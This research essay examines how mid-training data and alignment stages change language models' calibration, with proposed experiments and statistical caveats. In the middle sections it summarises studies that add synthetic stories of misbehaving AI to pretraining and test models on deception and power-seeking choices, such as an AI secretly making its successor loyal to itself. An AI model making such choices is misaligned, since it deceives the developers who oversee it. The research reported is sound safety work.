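Mid-training uses next-token loss, which favours calibrated probabilities on the training text. Exam questions may be harder than that text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learns to answer synthetic flashcards with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence. If its confidence doesn't fall enough on the harder exam questions, it may answer them with 85% confidence and 67% accuracy. Before mid-training, it might have had 55% confidence and 62% accuracy because it had less training on option letters. Accuracy would then have risen by 5 points, while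 7 points of underconfidence would have become 18 points of overconfidence.

Mistakes in the synthetic answers could have the opposite effect. If GPT-4o mini unpredictably marked the wrong option in 8% of the flashcards, the loss would discourage confidence above about 92%. Predictable mistakes, such as common misconceptions, would instead teach the model to be confidently wrong. Overfitting is less of a concern because the mix uses only 5.9 billion of the 21.6 billion tokens in Reddit-to-Flashcards.

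The easiest useful measurement requires no training. A researcher can measure ECE and average confidence minus accuracy on the same clean questions for Olmo 3 7B at the end of stage 1, at the end of mid-training and as the released base. Measuring confidence both from the probabilities of option letters and from agreement among samples would show whether any shift is confined to the multiple-choice format.

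Attributing a shift to the questions would require microanneals. Four versions, each starting from the stage-1 checkpoint and ending with a learning rate of zero, would separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the question-answer format.

| Version | Half of the 10B tokens | What it adds to web text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More web text | Nothing |
| 2 | Facts from Wikipedia as plain statements | Facts |
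| 3 | The same facts as questions with answers | Facts and practice with questions |
| 4 | Questions with answers about invented people and places | Practice with questions |

The other half is the same web text in every version. Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows the effect of the question form when the facts and the number of exposures are equal. Comparing versions 1 and 4 shows the effect of practice that brings no useful facts. A variant of version 3 with option letters would test the format that Reddit-to-Flashcards uses.

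The test should cover two sets of real facts: those included in versions 2 and 3, and those that appear only in stage 1. If version 3 beats version 2 on the second set, the question form has improved retrieval. If both beat version 1 only on the first set, the models have mainly learned the added facts. For each set, the researcher would report AUROC from answer text alongside the calibration measures, because a change in confidence that doesn't affect the ranking needs a different explanation from one that comes with better discrimination.

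With 5,000 questions at about 70% accuracy, average confidence minus accuracy would have a 95% interval of about ±1.3 points for each model. Three seeds per version would show whether results vary more than that between runs. The twelve runs would take about 4,000 H100 hours at the speed Ai2 reports for mid-training, or about three weeks on a server with eight H100s.

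## Estimating what alignment adds or removes

The effect of alignment on a model is the difference between the aligned checkpoint's results and the base model's results on the same questions. OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-4 in two calibration plots, using part of one test. In the same year, researchers made it for a family of open-weight models.

### Multiple-choice calibration in 2023

He et al. compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, assistants built from them, on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Every aligned model had a higher average expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. This calibration gap persisted as the models got larger, even though the accuracy gap shrank or even reversed.

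Worked examples in the prompt helped the base models most, by getting them to begin their replies with an answer letter. With five examples, the base models were much better calibrated. The aligned models already began with a letter, and the examples hardly changed their overconfidence. The measured harm from alignment therefore depends on the prompt. With no examples, the base model's trouble with the format raises its expected calibration error (ECE) and makes alignment look less harmful than it is.

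To find out what causes the overconfidence, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on a toy task in which the model picked the option containing a given word. Models trained only on the reply format stayed close to the base model's accuracy and ECE on MMLU. Models trained to choose the correct letter became overconfident on MMLU, although the toy task did not cover MMLU's subjects. DPO on response pairs with different letters did the most damage.

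This is better causal evidence than a comparison of finished models, because every version started from the same base and only the training signal differed. A likely explanation is that the toy task is easy enough to justify near-certainty, and the model carries this certainty over to harder questions. But the experiment covers one small model, and real alignment data is far more varied than the toy task.

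Much of the damage also seems to be fairly uniform overconfidence. He et al. divided Llama-2-Chat 70B's scores for the answer letters by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. They used five examples from each task to choose the T that best matched the base model's probabilities. This improved calibration on all seven tasks and left accuracy the same, because dividing by T can't change which letter ranks first.

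The fitted T estimates how much alignment sharpened the model's probabilities. A value of 1 means no sharpening. With T = 2.5, a base model's 70–30 split between two options becomes about 89–11 in the aligned model.

He and colleagues also followed two models through the stages of alignment. In Llama 7B, confidence rose during SFT and again during reinforcement learning. In Mistral 7B, it stayed level during SFT and rose sharply during DPO. The SFT version of Mistral 7B was the only aligned model that kept its base model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* later reported the same pattern for Mistral 7B with a different measure of confidence.

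The Llama result suggests that using a proper loss doesn't guarantee that SFT is harmless, since the example answers may be much easier or more predictable than the test questions. All these models are from 2023 and only open-weight, so the results are a guide to what to look for in a newer, fully open lineage.

### Sampled answers that collapse into one

Agreement among samples is a workable measure of a base model's confidence, but alignment can make it useless. If an aligned model gives the same answer ten times out of ten to most questions, its measured confidence on those questions is 100%, whether it is right or wrong.

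In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often a model's answers to the same question were all similar. Liu drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1, grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

| Lineage | Checkpoint | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
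|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| | Chat model | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B to Zephyr | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to Tülu 3 | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Alignment does not always cause collapse. Collapse affected more than a quarter of the questions for Qwen3-14B, but only one question out of 200 for Tülu 3. Ai2 has published Tülu 3's alignment data and recipe, though the Llama base model it was built on is only open-weight.

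Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, but the evidence is mixed. In the Zephyr lineage, the number of single-answer questions rose from three to eight out of 200 at DPO. The average number of groups, which uses all the questions, fell by about 0.6 at SFT and by about 0.6 again at DPO. In Tülu 3, this average fell at SFT, then recovered most of that loss during DPO and RLVR. Qwen hasn't released an SFT checkpoint for the model with by far the largest effect, so we can't tell which stage caused it.

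The 28.5% also depends heavily on the length of the answers, which Liu cut off at 40 tokens. In a check on 50 questions, the rate for Qwen's chat model was 32% at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Longer answers leave more room for different wording, which a character-based measure counts as variety. The base model's rate stayed near zero at every length. At 200 tokens, the comparison is about four questions out of 50 against none, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12 on an exact test). Liu also used 4-bit versions of the models, which store the weights at low precision, though the base and chat models had the same precision.

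The base models' ten answers fell into nine groups, but they didn't necessarily express nine different beliefs. Two sentences can agree that swallowed watermelon seeds are harmless and share few characters. Liu also used embedding models to group answers by meaning. Two of these models gave high rates of collapse for Mistral 7B Instruct, 78% and 92% of 50 questions, but their group counts for each question had a correlation of only 0.03. This low correlation suggests that the method can't reliably identify which questions have collapsed, though Liu treats the similar totals as confirmation.

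Collapse is also different from miscalibration. If a model says ten times that watermelon seeds are harmless, its certainty is justified. Collapse is harmful when wrong answers collapse too, because agreement then can't separate them from right ones, and its AUROC on the collapsed questions is 0.5 by definition. The uncertainty of Qwen's chat model about each next token still had an AUROC of 0.603 on such questions, which is weak but better than guessing. A study that measures only agreement could therefore report that alignment removed the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, even though the token probabilities still partly distinguish them.

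In the Zephyr lineage, average next-token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. These values correspond to choosing among about 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 equally likely tokens. DPO accounted for about 70% of the sharpening by this measure, but the two stages contributed equally when measured by the number of groups. A comparison of stages should report both measures, use the same length limit at every checkpoint, and give the share of collapsed questions next to any AUROC based on agreement.

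### Sensitivity and criterion from stage to stage

Two recent studies separate sensitivity from the criterion in models with released stage checkpoints, though neither measures how many facts a model knows.

Laubrock asked six open-weight base models and their aligned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Alignment lowered d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, by 0.34 on average. For an unbiased judge starting with a d′ of 1, accuracy would fall from 69% to 63%. In the two models with stage checkpoints, the change came at supervised fine-tuning, so preference training wasn't the cause.

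Some models labeled human texts as AI-written more often than they did AI texts. A shift in the criterion for answering "AI" can't produce this reversal, because it affects both kinds of text alike. Probes separated the texts well, so the models used the available information badly when answering.

Alignment also changed how strongly the prompt moved the criterion. Laubrock told the models what share of the texts were AI-written. If the stated share rises from 50% to 80%, an ideal judge raises its log-odds for "AI" by ln 4, or about 1.39, on every text. Base models shifted less than this, and most aligned models shifted more. A factual test that mentions how many statements are true could therefore shift base and aligned models by different amounts. It is safer to leave such hints out, because a researcher might mistake the difference for an effect of alignment on knowledge.

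Alignment helped on Laubrock's other task, judging whether statements with and without negation are true. Some base models had failed to use information that probes detected in them, and alignment largely corrected their answers. Although this task involves judging truth, the models improved at applying facts they already represented to sentences containing "not".

The direction of the effect can also depend on a small part of the SFT data. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook texts but became inverted on chat messages. Before attributing a change in factual judgments to SFT in general, a researcher should search the published SFT data for examples that involve the same kind of judgment as the test.

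In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations while it processed a sentence, either by setting some to zero or by adding random noise, then asked the model whether anything had been disturbed. Most of the eight models they tested answered "yes" more often as the disturbance got stronger, but Olmo 3.1 32B rarely answered "yes". Comparing its training stages, they found that DPO had made it more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, without making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

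A different form of the task also suggests that the ability was there. When Fornasiere and colleagues showed Olmo two sentences and asked which one they had disturbed, the base model did better than chance, and the SFT, DPO and RLVR versions were each right more than 95% of the time with a suitable disturbance. Reluctance to say "yes" matters much less here because one of the two sentences is always the answer. Olmo still replied "neither" when the disturbance was weak, so the researchers had to compare only the probabilities of A and B to get a usable score.

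Detecting noise doesn't require knowing capitals or dates, and DPO might affect the criterion only on odd questions about the model's own processing. If DPO has the same effect on factual questions, accuracy on a list of true and false statements will fall while AUROC stays the same. Olmo 3.1's SFT and DPO checkpoints are both public, so testing this requires no training. The test should include the reversed wording.

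### Crossing the data with the alignment

Comparing an aligned model with its base measures the effect of one alignment recipe on one base model. It can't show whether the recipe would have the same effect on a base model with different training data. Testing that requires a crossed design, in which researchers train base models on different data mixes and then apply identical post-training to each.

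Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two mixes.

| ECE | Mix A | Mix B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.04 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| After identical alignment | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Change | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

Alignment raises ECE by 0.10 on mix A and by 0.04 on mix B, so the average of 0.07 describes neither model. The effect of the data also varies, because mix B has higher ECE than mix A before alignment and lower ECE after it. The bottom right cell, −0.06, is the *interaction*, the amount by which the effect of alignment differs between the mixes. If it were zero, we could estimate the two effects separately and add them.

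A researcher who had only mix A would report that the recipe badly damages calibration, while one who had only mix B would report mild damage. Someone who compared the two finished assistants would conclude that mix B is better for calibration, although it produced the worse-calibrated base model.

An interaction in ECE can also be misleading, because ECE has no sign. Suppose both base models are underconfident throughout, by 4 points on mix A and 8 on mix B, and both aligned models are overconfident throughout, by 14 and 12 points. Average confidence minus accuracy rises by 18 points on mix A and 20 on mix B, so alignment has nearly the same effect on both models. ECE rises by 10 points on mix A and only 4 on mix B, because it treats underconfidence and overconfidence as the same kind of error. Average confidence minus accuracy should therefore be the main outcome, with ECE reported next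 to it.

Estimating an interaction also requires more data than estimating a simple difference, because the estimate combines the errors of four measurements. With 5,000 questions, the interval for a single model's average confidence minus accuracy is about ±1.3 points, while the interval for the interaction is about ±2.6 points if the errors are independent. Using the same questions for all four models should narrow the interaction's interval somewhat, but variation between training runs adds further uncertainty.

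### A real case with other outcomes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, carried out a crossed experiment of this kind. They asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what its training text has to do with AI. The base models had 6.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of pretraining on web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. There were four mixes:

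- ordinary web text
- web text without most of its discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining data
- ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave, about 1% of the tokens
- ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, also about 1%

Each model then went through the same SFT and DPO, which closely followed Olmo 3's recipe and used its SFT data. The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Articles were the source for 2,671 of the scenarios, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

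| Data mix | Article scenarios, base → aligned | Change | Textbook scenarios, base → aligned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 → 34.9 | −9.8 | 39.6 → 29.2 | −10.4 |
| AI discussion removed | 30.9 → 30.8 | −0.1 | 21.7 → 24.6 | +2.9 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 50.8 → 26.9 | −23.9 | 40.1 → 19.0 | −21.1 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2 → 13.2 | +4.0 | 5.9 → 9.6 | +3.7 |

The interaction between pretraining mix and post-training is large. Identical post-training lowered the misalignment rate by 24 points on one mix and raised it by 4 on another. The changes still differ on the log-odds scale, which allows for the fact that a model at 9% has little room to fall. On the article scenarios, they are −0.41, −0.01, −1.03 and +0.41 for the four mixes. The textbook scenarios show much the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on close matches between the documents and the test.

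The data still affected the models' behaviour after alignment, but less than before. The gap between the highest and lowest rates on the article scenarios fell from 42 points before post-training to 22 after it. The order also changed, with the model given added stories of misbehaving AI moving from the worst of the four to the second best. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

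That explanation needs more support, because the reversal depended on when the team added the misbehaving-AI documents. When they added them only during mid-training, the misalignment rate fell from 67.2% before post-training to 44.6% after it. When they added them at the very end of base training, it fell from 73.5% to 45.7%. After post-training, both models were still more misaligned than the one with ordinary web text. In the model that did show the reversal, the misalignment rate had also dropped sharply at the start of mid-training, although the share of misbehaving-AI documents hadn't changed, and the team couldn't explain why.

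Each mix had only one training run, and the published error bars cover variation between prompt wordings, not between runs. The order of the training data also differed between some models. A surprising result for a single mix could therefore be partly due to chance, though a drop as large as the one from 44.7% to 9.2% is unlikely to be.

Another weakness of the before-and-after changes is that the base and aligned models had different prompts. The base prompts began by telling the model that it was an AI, but the prompts behind the aligned figures in the table didn't. When a system prompt told the aligned models that they were AI assistants, the rate for ordinary web text was 41.0%, so post-training seems to have lowered it by 3.7 points instead of 9.8. Adding the system prompt changed the other three rates by less than a point. Comparisons between mixes at the same stage are safer because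 all four models had the same prompts at each stage.

The choice of post-training data matters too. Its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, while the scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The effects of the pretraining data may have persisted partly because post-training did not directly counter them.

### How little it takes to override the data

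In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later training does oppose the earlier data. They used different models and an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter that ignores cost or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. After general SFT, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 example assignments.

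In the main version, the charter and the lowest cost always led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was correct. When the two conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples (164) with ones in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter lowered that rate to 13%. The paper gives the size of this conflicting data as both 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, but either figure is tiny compared with 190 million.

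The result was similar in the reverse case. A model trained on documents about cost-cutting clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the ambiguous examples, but 46% of the time when 2% of those examples favoured the charter. The documents' effect also depended on the type of later training. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without visible reasoning.

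Baines and colleagues mostly ran one seed per condition, and their last fine-tuning stage used the same narrow task as the test, which gave the conflicting examples much more influence than they would have in a general SFT mix. Their result doesn't contradict that of Tice and colleagues, whose post-training had little to do with their test. Together, the two results suggest that an effect of earlier data survives alignment when the alignment data doesn't determine the tested behavior, but that even a few conflicting examples may remove it.

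The overridden model could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer following rules over profit about as often as the model that followed the charter. Testing only what the model could state would have missed the change in its behavior. Calibration could be affected similarly, since a few hundred SFT examples of confident answers to hard questions might change how the model expresses confidence without changing what it knows.

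### Bringing the design to calibration

These crossed experiments mostly measured outcomes other than calibration. Tice and colleagues measured choices between actions, and Baines and colleagues measured which motive a model followed. *EvoLM* (2025) crossed the amounts, not the contents, of pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning in more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters, and mainly measured language modelling and problem solving. These experiments make it plausible that the effect of alignment on calibration depends on the data, but they don't estimate how much.

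Tice and colleagues tested factual accuracy after post-training. The four main models scored between 51% and 53% on MMLU and between 9% and 11% on PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known facts. These scores were nearly the same even though the differences in data had changed the models' choices so much, which makes sense because the mixes differed in what they contained about AI, not about history or science.

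The released models' factual training text is so similar that alignment should change their calibration on ordinary factual questions by similar amounts. Any spread between the four changes is therefore a rough estimate of how much the result varies from run to run. A researcher could measure this spread without any new training, and would then know how large an interaction has to be to stand out from that variation.

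A good starting point for studying the interaction itself is the proposed set of four microanneals that would separate added facts from practice with questions. Applying Olmo 3's SFT and DPO to each would make the experiment a crossed design. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for SFT, which would take roughly 130 H100 hours per model at the speed Ai2 reports for mid-training. With three seeds per version, SFT for all twelve models would take about 1,600 H100 hours, or a little over a week on a server with eight H100s. DPO would take additional time.

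The experiment would test the prediction that mid-training on questions makes alignment look less harmful to calibration. If this training has already made the base model overconfident on multiple-choice tests, SFT and DPO may add little overconfidence. Average confidence minus accuracy would then rise more during alignment in the web-only version than in the two versions with questions, even if all of them ended up about equally overconfident. If the rise is the same in all four versions, the existing comparisons between Olmo 3's base and its assistants are a fair estimate of alignment's effect on calibration, at least for these changes to the data.

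## Deciding how far a result carries over to other models

Model families differ in many ways besides their question-answer data, so we can't tell from scores alone which difference matters. Ettinger and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B scored 75.5 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 56.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 84.5 for Qwen3 8B. Suppose the three families' base models ranked in the same order at separating true statements from false ones. That wouldn't be enough to conclude that Olmo 3 beat Llama 3.1 because of its synthetic questions, or that Qwen's developers used even more of them.

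### What else differs between families

| Difference | Example | Possible effect on a factual test |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Olmo 3's derives from OpenAI's cl100k | Splits names differently, which changes scores per token |
| Architecture | Three of every four layers in Olmo 3 can look back only 4,096 tokens; Llama 3 has no such limit | Changes how the model uses long prompts |
| Number of tokens | 5.9T in Olmo 3's pretraining, 15T in Apertus 1.5's | More exposures to rare facts |
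| Learning-rate schedule | Constant for Soofi S's first 20T tokens; down to 10% of its peak by the end of Olmo 3 7B's stage 1 | Changes how long the model retains facts |
| Repetition | Olmo 3's best web pages appear up to seven times | More exposures, but a risk of overfitting |
| Weight averaging | Ai2 averaged runs for Olmo 3 32B but not for the 7B | Raises some scores and may change confidence |

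The tokenizer is easy to overlook. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differ only in their tokenizers. The models' scores on standard benchmarks differed noticeably, and Altıntaş and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because they mostly trained one model per tokenizer.

The models also saw different amounts of text, though each trained on about 100 billion tokens. That is 471 GB of text with Gemma 2's tokenizer but 100 GB with ByT5's, which treats every byte as a token. Token counts from different model families are therefore not quite comparable. If the title of *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) is right, there is also no simple correction, such as adjusting for vocabulary size. That work used the TokSuite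 models and smaller ones of its own.

One run per family also gives too few scores to separate the possible causes. Ettinger and colleagues compare Olmo 3 7B with models from three other fully open families, Marin, Apertus and Gaperon. If every difference in the table, and the amount of question-answer data, added a fixed number of points to a model's score, we would have to estimate seven effects and a shared baseline from four scores, and infinitely many combinations would fit.

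Ettinger and colleagues' comparison also includes six open-weight model families, but the models' developers don't say enough about the data. None of the 27 open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's audit met the criterion for domain composition.

### Changing the architecture while the data stays the same

The amount each difference adds also isn't fixed, at least for architecture. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer and learning-rate schedule, and then trained each model on 10 billion tokens of long documents. Ai2 has released the models as OlmPool.

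The models differ mainly in four features that vary among the Llama, Qwen and Olmo designs:

- how the network normalizes its internal values, especially those that determine which tokens it attends to
- grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the attention calculations
- sliding windows, which limit some layers to nearby tokens
- the length of the text sequences in pretraining, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens

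Scores on HELMET, a test of working with long inputs, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4 at a length of 32,000 tokens. The effect of one feature depended on the others. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. A researcher who had measured the effect of sliding windows in one model family therefore couldn't use that measurement to correct another family's score.

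Llama 3 was known to adapt well to long documents, but its pretraining data is undisclosed, so the data could have been the reason. When both architectures were trained on the same data, Llama 3's scored 52.4 and Olmo 3's scored 47.5. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that Llama 3's advantage is primarily architectural.

The 4.9-point gap is less certain than the overall range of 26.5 points. In four pairs of models that differed only in their random starting weights, scores differed by 1.2 to 4.5 points, so chance could account for much of the gap but is unlikely to explain the full range.

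These results are about long inputs, not factual discrimination. The 26 models scored close together on short tests, including MMLU and school science. Changing only the starting weights could move a short-test score by up to 58% of the range across the models. The short tests also measured bits per byte, which isn't a measure of discrimination.

A researcher could measure factual discrimination without training anything by running all 26 models on one fixed set of true and false statements about common facts. The spread in AUROC would show roughly how large a gap between families could come from architecture and chance together.

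### Calibration rankings depend on accuracy

Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of calibration between families. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that a model can get a lower ECE just by answering more questions correctly. Suppose models A and B both give every answer a confidence of 0.9, but A is right 80% of the time and B 60%. A's ECE is then 0.10 and B's is 0.30.

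One of their corrections reweights A's answers to match B's accuracy. Each right answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each wrong answer gets 0.4/0.2 = 2. A's weighted accuracy is then 60% and its ECE is 0.30, the same as B's. Another correction keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. When Yang and colleagues applied these corrections to pairs of Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models, the model that had seemed better calibrated often came out worse.

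These corrections can mislead too. Suppose model A has a confidence of 0.8 in every answer and is right 80% of the time, while model B has a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. Reweighting A to 60% accuracy gives it an ECE of 0.20, so the more accurate model now looks worse calibrated. A study should report both the raw and the corrected results, and treat the ranking as uncertain if it differs between them. The same applies to two checkpoints of one lineage that differ a lot in accuracy.

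### How much chance matters

A developer who trains the same model twice, with different starting weights and data order, gets two different models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PolyPythias* by retraining five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, to get ten runs of each. Accuracy was mostly consistent within a size, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy.

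Individual answers varied more between runs than total scores did. On two sets of science questions, Cohen's kappa between runs was about 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If two runs would agree on 25% of answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that runs with similar scores gave different answers to more than a third of the questions.

Even if a model answers a question correctly and its corpus contains a relevant page, another run on the same corpus might get the question wrong, so it is safer to test many similar facts than to rely on one. Separate runs of a larger model probably agree more often on easy questions because they get most of them right, but PolyPythias has no model above 410 million parameters with which to check this.

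Chance variation persists in somewhat larger models. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between training runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Much of this variation remained when the runs differed only in their starting weights.

Keeping only the starting weights or only the data order constant does little to reduce variation between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a 300-million-parameter model's loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Each figure comes from only five runs, so the differences between them mean little. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used PolyPythias runs to study which kinds of text contribute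 most at each point in training, and found that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights.

Runs that branch from a late checkpoint vary much less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training on three separate sets of data. The average scores on ten benchmarks were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. MMLU scores varied by 0.2 points, and scores on a test of common sense varied by 1.7. This is encouraging for microanneals, but the three runs shared the first 90% of training, so they don't measure how much a second full run would differ.

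Chance can also reverse the apparent effect of a dataset. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether models benefit from training on artificial sequences before ordinary text. In one configuration repeated with three seeds, the effect on each group of downstream tasks had the same sign in all three runs. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that the artificial sequences either helped or hurt grammar.

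Alignment training also needs repeated runs. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between seeds was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 test questions. Even if Olmo 3's DPO checkpoint is clearly more overconfident than its SFT checkpoint, running the same DPO recipe again might not produce the same change.

Heineman and colleagues' substitute for repeated runs, variation between late checkpoints, wouldn't reveal a run that went wrong early and then settled down.

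### Extrapolating to larger models

Ai2 trained the Olmicro models with a single recipe but gave the larger ones more text, which complicates extrapolating from small models to larger ones. The largest model is about 10 times the size of the smallest and was trained on about 12 times as much text.

Suppose each doubling of size adds *a* points to the benchmark average and each doubling of text adds *b*. The average rose from 27.4 to 56.5, so

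3.3a + 3.6b = 29.1

The two scores fit equally well whether size explains the whole difference between them (*a* = 8.8, *b* = 0) or text does (*a* = 0, *b* = 8.1). Ai2's trend line can therefore predict the score of a larger Olmicro model trained on proportionately more text, but not the effect of size alone.

Intermediate checkpoints let a researcher compare models of different sizes after the same amount of training text. The 2.7B model's checkpoint at about 423 billion tokens has trained on as much text as the 275M model had by the end of pretraining. The checkpoint's learning rate would probably still be high, so a researcher should first run a short stage that lowers it to zero. The four K2 Horizon models that share a corpus don't need this matching. According to MBZUAI, the family's 0.9B model has a smaller vocabulary than the other five, so differences between it and the others may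 not come from size alone.

Some fully open models are now large. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, and the largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. IFM calls the K2 Horizon model competitive with closed frontier models on tests of tool use and long tasks. Even if that is right, models can get similar scores for different reasons, and similar scores don't imply similar calibration.

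### Applying results to undisclosed models

Some findings are more likely than others to carry over to undisclosed models. Base models from several developers are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, and there is a theoretical reason to expect next-token training to produce this calibration. It is therefore reasonable to expect it in a closed frontier base model, though outsiders usually can't test one. The benefit of Reddit-to-Flashcards is much less certain to carry over, because the evidence comes from Ai2's experiments with its own models.

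Word counts from an open corpus may also help show whether a result carries over to other models. For pairs of siblings in which the less common name appeared up to 1,000 times in Dolma 1.7, He and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B recognized true statements 1.22 times as often when the more common name came first as when it came second. The ratio was also above 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, although the overlap between their training data and Dolma is unknown.

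The similar ratios suggest that the counts mostly measure how famous someone is. If the counts captured something specific to Ai2's data, we would expect OLMo 2 to follow them more closely than the other models do.

A better test would use names that are common in one open corpus and rare in another. If each model's answers follow the counts from its own corpus, its training text affects those answers in ways that the names' general fame doesn't explain. For Llama and Qwen, the same names could show which open corpus is the better stand-in for their own pretraining data.

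### How much lineage comparisons and retraining solve

Researchers who work with open models can argue that they rarely need to compare families, because comparisons within a lineage and microanneals from one checkpoint hold most differences between families constant. To test whether a result holds in other families, they can repeat the microanneal from an Apertus or Marin checkpoint. If the effect appears in every family, the conclusion is stronger because the families differ.

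This works even for open-weight models, since both runs start from the same weights whatever the earlier data was. But if question-answer data doesn't help Qwen, that could be because Qwen had already trained on plenty of it, which outsiders can't check.

The reply is right about most of the confounds between families, but some problems remain. An effect measured in one lineage may depend on that lineage's architecture or earlier data, just as the effect of sliding windows depends on grouped-query attention. Microanneals also can't show what the first few trillion tokens contributed, because testing that requires pretraining from scratch.

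Testing only a few lineages also weakens the evidence. If a dataset had no effect, the results would still all move in the predicted direction one time in eight with three lineages, and one time in 32 with five. Both figures assume that the lineages are independent, but open families borrow heavily from each other. For example, AMD's Instella-MoE used Olmo 3's mid-training mix, so agreement between those two models is weaker evidence than agreement between families with separate data.

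### The weakest design for each claim

Every design in the table assumes clean test items and comparable prompts.

| Claim | Weakest design that can support it |
|---|---|
| This assistant is more overconfident than its base model | Both checkpoints on the same questions |
| The change happened during DPO | The checkpoints just before and just after DPO |
| This DPO recipe reliably causes the change | Several DPO runs with different seeds from one SFT checkpoint |
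| Adding this question-answer data improves discrimination in Olmo 3 | Microanneals with and without the data, several seeds each |
| The question form helps, beyond the facts it contains | Microanneals with the same facts as questions and as plain statements, several seeds each |
| The effect of alignment depends on the earlier data | The same alignment applied to models with different data, several runs of each combination |
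| Olmo 3's base discriminates better than Llama 3.1's | Both base models on the same statements, with more than one scoring rule |
| Olmo 3's pretraining data explains its advantage over another open family | One architecture and tokenizer trained on both corpora with one schedule, several seeds each |
| The effect of a dataset holds across families | The same microanneals in several lineages that share little data |
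| Calibration improves with model size alone | Several sizes trained on the same text with one recipe, and seeds to measure chance variation |
| A closed frontier model owes its calibration to its pretraining data | Retraining by the developer; outsiders have no adequate design |
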